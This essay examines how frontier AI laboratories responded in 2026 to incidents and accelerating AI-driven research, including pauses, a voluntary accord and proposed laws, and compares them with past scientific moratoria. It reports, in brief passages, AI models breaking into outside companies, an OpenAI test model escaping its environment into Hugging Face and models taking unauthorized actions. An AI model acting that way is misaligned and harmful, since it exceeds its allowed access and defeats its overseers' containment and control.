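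On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had been accelerating its own development since about the summer, and because of the Hugging Face incident, which he said every laboratory should treat as if it had happened to them. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally some coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

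Altman and Musk agreed within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the "details need working through". Altman also put off OpenAI's stock market listing, telling *Fortune* that with everything happening in safety it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Asked about the dangers, President Trump said people were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. His administration had already ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

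On September 29 Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. At each company, an internal team and then an outside auditor must check that this monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors must make sure the company fixes any problems. The commitments are voluntary for now, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a sentence saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, so each company can pick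 its own auditor.

On November 22, Pachocki published the most specific proposal for a limit, a shared ceiling on pretraining loss. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he gave no initial level or starting date. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to it. Altman thought the companies could pursue it under the accord, in which they had promised to work out standards together.

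Eight days later, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies, and limit both the speed of recursive self-improvement and the growth of capabilities. Anthropic would start following parts of it voluntarily. For example, it would try waiting 14 days before using a new, more capable model to help build the next one.

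### How deep the change went

A laboratory can change its statements without changing the models it trains. The table compares the responses to the 2023 letter and to the events of 2026 at four levels.

| Level | After the 2023 letter | By early December 2026 | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Laboratory heads warned of danger but saw no reason to slow down | Heads of four rival laboratories supported a slower pace | Large |
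| Binding commitments | No enforceable limit on speed | No enforceable limit on speed, but a voluntary accord on audits | Very small |
| Staff and compute | OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of its 2023 compute, then dissolved the team | Anthropic and OpenAI moved staff to safety and security, but gave few figures for compute | Small |
| Training runs and releases | No leading laboratory announced a pause | Two laboratories paused some training for weeks, and one delayed pretraining | Moderate, but temporary |

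Executives had talked about catastrophe for years, sometimes to the benefit of their own reputations, but in these statements they said that their own products were improving too fast. OpenAI changed its position the most. In June, before outsiders knew of the break-ins, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause. OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no one company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By September, Altman agreed with a competitor about what the companies themselves should do.

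Statements have not led to obligations, partly for legal reasons. Competitors who agree to develop a product more slowly may be breaking competition law, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination will need government support. In August the government introduced a security review for new models, but it is voluntary. Binding rules could become harder to avoid now that the Democrats have won control of Congress, though Trump still opposes broad restrictions.

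The number of staff reassigned is also modest. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and had asked some pretraining researchers to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing new features, but each team could return to its old job after meeting certain security standards. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reported that Anthropic said in November it had also reassigned dozens of technical employees and was moving more than 100 others. By the LinkedIn count, a hundred people are just under 2% of Anthropic's workforce. OpenAI says it is using significantly more compute to monitor its models' reasoning, but without knowing how much, nobody can tell whether safety's share of its compute has grown.

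The difference from 2023 is clearest in training runs. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, then resumed most of it. These pauses were expensive and unplanned, which makes them better evidence of the companies' concern than an essay, but they were also short. On September 28 OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour, but the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November.

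Anthropic's delay in November went further than the summer's pauses. It applied to pretraining, the stage that has recently brought the biggest advances, and Amodei says it was a precaution rather than a reaction to an incident. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards and limited the internal use of another, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The same report says the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier.

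### Progress sped up at the same time

Anthropic let METR, the independent evaluator, study its internal data for about 11 weeks up to late October. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where success is easy to define. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. People who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The company's overall progress had only doubled, so either they overestimated the gain or their own speed was not what limited the company's progress.

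The investigation covered the weeks after the summer's pauses. Three unreleased models finished training around that time, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Anthropic had evidently kept producing more capable models even though it had paused some reinforcement learning. Outsiders could not have seen this from the public models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that those models alone would fit a single jump in the spring followed by progress at the old rate.

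If Anthropic made no progress during the six-week delay, it would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year, at METR's figure of 1.9 times the old speed, as it used to make in 87 weeks. That is about 1.7 times the old yearly rate. Assuming no progress exaggerates the delay's effect, because smaller-scale research continues. The company would have to stop completely for about 25 weeks a year to return to the old rate.

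Amodei calls the six-week delay "substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. That gap is a fair measure of what Anthropic may lose to OpenAI or Google, but society's gain is better measured against Amodei's own estimate. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that time.

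The 14-day wait is also short compared with the month or two between Anthropic's recent internal models. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would be a much more serious restriction because it is at least as long as most of those gaps. Even then, researchers could keep using the previous model to build the next one.

Other companies did not slow down when Anthropic did. Google released its Gemini 4 models in quick succession, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported his remarks in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the day before Anthropic announced its delay. A month earlier, Google had said its progress showed no significant speed-up, so it is uncertain how much faster the laboratory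 is moving.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Investors may value a reputation for safety. The analyst Carolina Milanesi had told TheWrap in September that "safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for". They may also have concluded that six weeks was too short to hurt the business. The shares had been trading for only eleven days, so the rise may have had another cause. If investors reward restraint, the commercial pressure against it is weaker than in the race model. But a higher share price makes it easier to raise money for the next model.

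### Doubts about the slowdown

Outsiders cannot verify that Anthropic has delayed anything. They would need to know when the run was originally due to start, and whether the chips, data and design were ready by then. A company that needed six more weeks for technical reasons could call the delay a precaution. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, made a similar complaint about the summer's pauses, telling Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

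METR's investigation gives some support to both sides of this argument. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". That is a good reason not to rely on a company's own account, but the public knows about the understatement because Anthropic gave METR access. Evaluators with that kind of access could confirm a starting date fairly easily.

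Anthropic then removed much of METR's evidence from the published version. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He argues, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other laboratories "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI development could make the danger worse. But a company could use it to withhold almost anything about its research. Giving a government agency confidential access would address this concern better than redaction does.

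An outsider did put some pressure on Anthropic over its own rules. After seeing METR's report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Five days after the report came out, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. McCandlish had already promised a statement on the subject, so Cotra may only have made it more awkward to delay.

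Some also suspect that large companies want rules because rules will hurt their smaller rivals. Audits, resident evaluators and board committees cost a small company a larger share of its budget. The suspicion is less plausible for a common limit on capability, which would stop the leaders first and let the others catch up. Amodei's position on the law also counts against this suspicion. According to Mowshowitz, he wants states to remain free to go further than federal law, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they have complied with the rules. A company trying to protect itself would normally want one weak federal law that overrides the states and shields it from lawsuits.

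Mowshowitz is more worried that companies will satisfy the rules only on paper. He does not see how to specify a risk report that a determined company could not manipulate, and points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and a separate policy of its own. Nearly all the large laboratories already test their models before release, so requiring tests changes little unless somebody can act on a bad result. Amodei's proposal, which Congress has not passed, would let regulators block a model's training or release.

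The most basic objection is that slowing down does not change the direction of research. If Anthropic starts the same training run in January with the same chips, the field will have followed the same course with a six-week delay. Investment figures support this reading. In late October, three months after the Hugging Face incident, the four largest technology companies were forecasting more capital spending for the year than they had in January. There is also no sign that the incidents have moved money towards methods that depend less on size.

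Amodei would not regard this as a failure, because he never proposed another direction. He thinks scaling can be safe if safety research has time to keep up, so he cares about the gap between the two. On that view, a delay is useful only if researchers use it well. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and OpenAI is training its models to stop and ask when a task is impossible. These measures repair real faults that the incidents exposed, but neither company has shown that the measures would be enough for a much more capable model.

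Pachocki's proposal and the last part of Amodei's would change how laboratories decide to scale, as well as how fast they do it. Under either, the decision to train a larger model would depend on whether safety research had reached an agreed milestone, as well as whether the laboratory could pay for the training. The field would still scale up, but safety researchers would help decide when.

### What the incidents added to the arguments

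The break-ins gave critics an answer to some objections that they had never been able to rebut by argument. Researchers interviewed in 2022 had said that testing would catch errors before release, or that they wanted to see examples in current systems. At OpenAI the failure happened during a test, on a model that customers could not use. The company published a detailed account of it, so engineers could study a documented loss of control.

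The breach also seems to have affected people who had known the safety arguments for years. Altman, who helped found OpenAI partly out of concern about advanced AI, called it the first he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said it had forced the company to pause training. The link between the incident and the decision is fairly direct, because OpenAI stopped the kind of training it held partly responsible and resumed as new controls became available.

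The connection is much harder to establish for the later and larger changes. In June, before the public knew about any of the break-ins, Anthropic had asked for the option of a slowdown. Nolan reports that it began moving its 150 engineers to security work in April, three months before OpenAI's disclosure. Amodei gave the acceleration of AI research as his first reason for slowing down, ahead of the Hugging Face incident, and said no incident caused the November delay. By then Anthropic had also sold shares to the public, and American voters had elected a Congress more likely to regulate it. Any of these could have led a prudent executive to announce a delay.

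The arguments may have mattered more than the timing suggests. People who had never heard of the loss-of-control critique could have treated the Hugging Face incident as an ordinary security failure, fixable with better isolation and stronger passwords. A week after the disclosure, more than a thousand employees were ready to sign a statement about the pace of AI, so many of them must have been worried already. The incident gave them an occasion to say so together, which was less risky than speaking alone.

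Incidents have not slowed every company down. Gemini had broken into three companies, as many as Claude had, and Google still brought out new models faster. Incidents also seem to have little effect while they are secret. Google's happened in May and the Australian one in June, and OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble in late May, but the laboratories announced their pauses only after Hugging Face had detected an intrusion and made it public. The later cases may have been more serious. But if publicity made the difference, a company that decides when to disclose an incident also has considerable control over when the pressure to slow down begins. Amodei's proposed law would reduce that control by requiring companies to disclose serious incidents publicly.

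## What has made other sciences change direction

The incidents of 2026 led some laboratories to pause for a few weeks but did not change what they build. This reflects less badly on machine learning because other sciences also seldom change course when somebody raises a good objection. Established fields can be slow to take up new ideas even when nobody's safety is involved. But biologists have several times stopped work they thought dangerous, under conditions that machine learning only partly shares.

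### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. Using software that groups papers by topic, they found 3,076 narrow subfields in which these researchers had been working. They matched these with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent researchers were still alive, and compared how publication changed in the two groups after each death. This separates the effect of the death from the ordinary rise and decline of a research topic.

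| Papers in the dead scientist's subfields | Change relative to matched subfields |
|---|---|
| By the scientist's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, counting only papers that became the most cited 1% | +38% |
| All papers | +5%, which could be chance |

Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research, and mostly did not cite the dead scientist. The stars are unlikely to have blocked them on purpose, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a panel that reviewed federal grant applications. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had instead been reluctant to challenge a leading scientist. The number of papers by outsiders rose by about 13% where the star had been among the more cited half, and by only 4% elsewhere. The increase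 also seemed smaller where the star's co-authors received much of the subfield's funding, though that evidence is weaker.

Machine learning may have the same problem, since its leaders' reputations can put off newcomers even if the leaders are welcoming. But several of its most famous figures have challenged its direction. Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised the work on AlexNet, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and LeCun left Meta to pursue world models. The field kept scaling without their support. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to industrial research, or to fields that need expensive equipment, where insiders are more likely to take over from other insiders. Frontier machine learning is both industrial and expensive, so outsiders who are no longer afraid of the leading figures still need to get chips.

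### When a field becomes very large

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, with artificial intelligence among the ten largest. They expected a field's growth to slow the acceptance of new ideas because readers with too many papers to read judge each one by how it relates to work they already know, and because new ideas that arrive all at once compete for attention, so none spreads far.

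One of their measures shows whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. If 30 papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only its references, D is 0.2. A paper counts as disruptive if D is above zero.

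| Papers published in the subject that year | Share that were disruptive | Share with a D typical of the top 5% of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

The most cited papers also became harder to displace as a subject grew. The correlation between one year's ranking of a subject's 50 most cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 when the subject published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it published 100,000. A correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same.

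The three leading machine learning conferences accepted more than four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. On Chu and Evans's curve, that much growth would reduce the share of papers that are disruptive from about 39% to 25%. The conferences are only part of the field, so this indicates the size of the effect but is not an estimate for machine learning as a whole.

Citations are an imperfect measure of progress. Since 1982, the most cited article in molecular biology has been a 1976 paper on a method for measuring protein, yet nobody would call the field stagnant. Fields also tend to grow as they age, and a mature field may have good reasons to settle on a set of classic papers. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans accept that they cannot exclude this explanation, although field size still had an effect when they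 accounted for the passage of time.

A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls its conclusion plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily test, such as deep learning itself. The exception fits one of Chu and Evans's results. Papers that reached the most cited 0.1% typically took nine years in small subjects, while in the largest subjects papers got there in less than a year or not at all. A method that sets a benchmark record can spread that quickly, as reasoning models did. Ideas that need years of work before they produce results, including many safety ideas and alternatives to scaling, are at a much greater disadvantage in a large field.

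### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists can also stop a line of work because they are afraid of it. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, urged Berg to stop the experiment. Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) recounts that Mertz gave it up, and Berg later agreed to hold off too. But their decision did not bind other scientists, and by 1974 some were requesting materials for the same kind of experiment. Berg was "really shocked", according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

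That July, Berg and ten colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped invent the technique. The group had no power to enforce its request and many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

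The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, including 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work could resume. Under the terms in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), researchers had to match their precautions to the estimated risk, and some experiments, such as cloning toxin genes, still had to wait. The prospect of weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory made agreement easier. For some experiments, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules issued in 1976 required strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive. Congress never passed a law on the subject, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money.

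*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) argues that the pause in recombinant DNA experiments was worthwhile because it won the public's trust and helped to avoid restrictive laws. It also reports that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health, so a sceptic could call the pause a false alarm.

The restraint weakened once there was money to be made. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Yi sees little evidence that the rules effectively controlled the commercial races. Berg himself doubts that a meeting like Asilomar could settle disputes in which people have strong economic interests.

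### The pause on virus research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Two laboratories did this to H5N1, a bird flu that killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, and produced viruses that passed more readily between mammals. In early 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, but it lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates*.

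On October 17, 2014, after its own laboratories had mishandled anthrax, smallpox and H5N1, the US government stopped funding new work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and other scientists had called for a halt that summer. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the decision surprised many researchers, though Lipsitch called it "really excellent news".

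*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the pause covered every federal agency but exempted research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Agencies could refuse grants, but the government could only ask people already doing such work with other money to stop, as BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) noted. Officials expected to finish their review in 2015, according to BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014), but the pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing risky proposals one by one.

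One of the department's principles concerns replacing a dangerous experiment with a safer one. Evans (2018) argues in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* that this principle is too narrow, because a different kind of experiment might serve the same values, such as protecting public health. The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024. A year later, just before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy to replace it.

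### The warning against mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which often recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules. Most of the viruses and predators that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria could not attack it either.

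The group asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and had abandoned the project. The request has no end date, and no authority can enforce it worldwide. Chemists can still make individual mirror molecules, which might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Scientists also give up very little by complying, because nobody was expected to be able to build a mirror bacterium for at least ten years. For the same reason, it is too early to call the warning a success.

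### A warning that did not stop the work

People remember these cases partly because somebody stopped, so they can help explain how restraint works but not how often it does. The hydrogen bomb is an important case in which restraint failed. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against an all-out effort to build one. Their chairman was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The advisers thought atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack.

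In January 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, largely for fear that the Soviet Union would build one first. The United States tested one in November 1952. Some of the scientists' resistance had faded by then. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the design that physicists found in 1951 was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

A legal ban can also fail. Imperiale and Casadevall point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025) that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. The treaty had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union, expecting a military advantage, secretly ran an enormous weapons programme in violation of it for years. Molecular biologists kept their voluntary promise for seven months because most of them had little to gain by breaking it.

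### The conditions for restraint

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Virus research, 2014 | Mirror life, 2024 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Machine learning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to do the work | Few, but rising fast | Few | None yet | One government, later two | Several companies in at least two countries |
| Main source of money | Government | Government | Mostly public funders | Government | Companies and investors |
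| Money at stake | Little at first | Little | Little | Little, but a military advantage | Over $700 billion of capital spending this year |
| Safer substitute | Weakened bacteria | For some purposes | Mirror molecules | Atomic bombs, according to the advisers | For some tasks |
| Harm already done | None known | Accidents, but not in the paused experiments | None | None | Several kinds, but no catastrophe |
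| Result | Seven-month pause, then rules | Three-year funding pause, then rules | Request still stands | Built within three years | Short pauses, no binding limit on speed |

Machine learning has some advantage in coordinating a change of direction, because only a few companies can train a frontier model and they depend on a small number of chip suppliers. In 1974, by contrast, a competent biochemist could start recombinant DNA work with materials from a colleague. But even fewer groups could build the hydrogen bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union still raced to build it.

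Government funders have little leverage over machine learning. The NIH could end a project by refusing a grant, but no agency has that power over Google or OpenAI. The nearest equivalent would be control over advanced chips, which the US government already uses against China.

Machine learning differs most from the biological cases in how much money is at stake. A biologist who complied with the 1974 moratorium might have published a few papers late, whereas a company that stops scaling up may lose its customers and best researchers. The insulin race suggests that much smaller sums can weaken restraint.

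Small or specialised models match large ones on some tasks, but no known substitute offers the general abilities that customers now pay for. Biologists, by contrast, could get much the same knowledge from weakened bacteria. The equivalent in machine learning would be a model that is just as capable but cannot act outside its test environment. OpenAI believed its test environment could contain its models until they broke into Hugging Face.

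None of the biologists' pauses followed serious harm from the experiments themselves, and Berg's group had almost no data. Critics of scaling have far more evidence than Berg's group did, so the absence of a catastrophe cannot by itself explain why laboratories keep scaling up.

Timing probably matters more. Berg writes that scientists settled the DNA question before an "entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition developed", and the warning about mirror life came at an even earlier stage. The open letter calling for a pause in AI training came in 2023, after ChatGPT had set off a commercial race. A pause would have been much easier ten years earlier, but hardly anyone would have seen a reason for it.

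The biologists also asked for less than some critics of AI do. They halted particular experiments while the rest of genetic engineering went ahead, and the technique came to dominate biology. Giving up scaling would be a much larger change, closer to giving up genetic engineering itself. OpenAI's two-week halt to some reinforcement learning and Anthropic's planned delay in pretraining are more like the 1974 pause, except that each company sets its own conditions for starting again. At Asilomar, researchers from many competing laboratories agreed on those conditions in front of reporters, and their main funder turned them into rules within 17 months.
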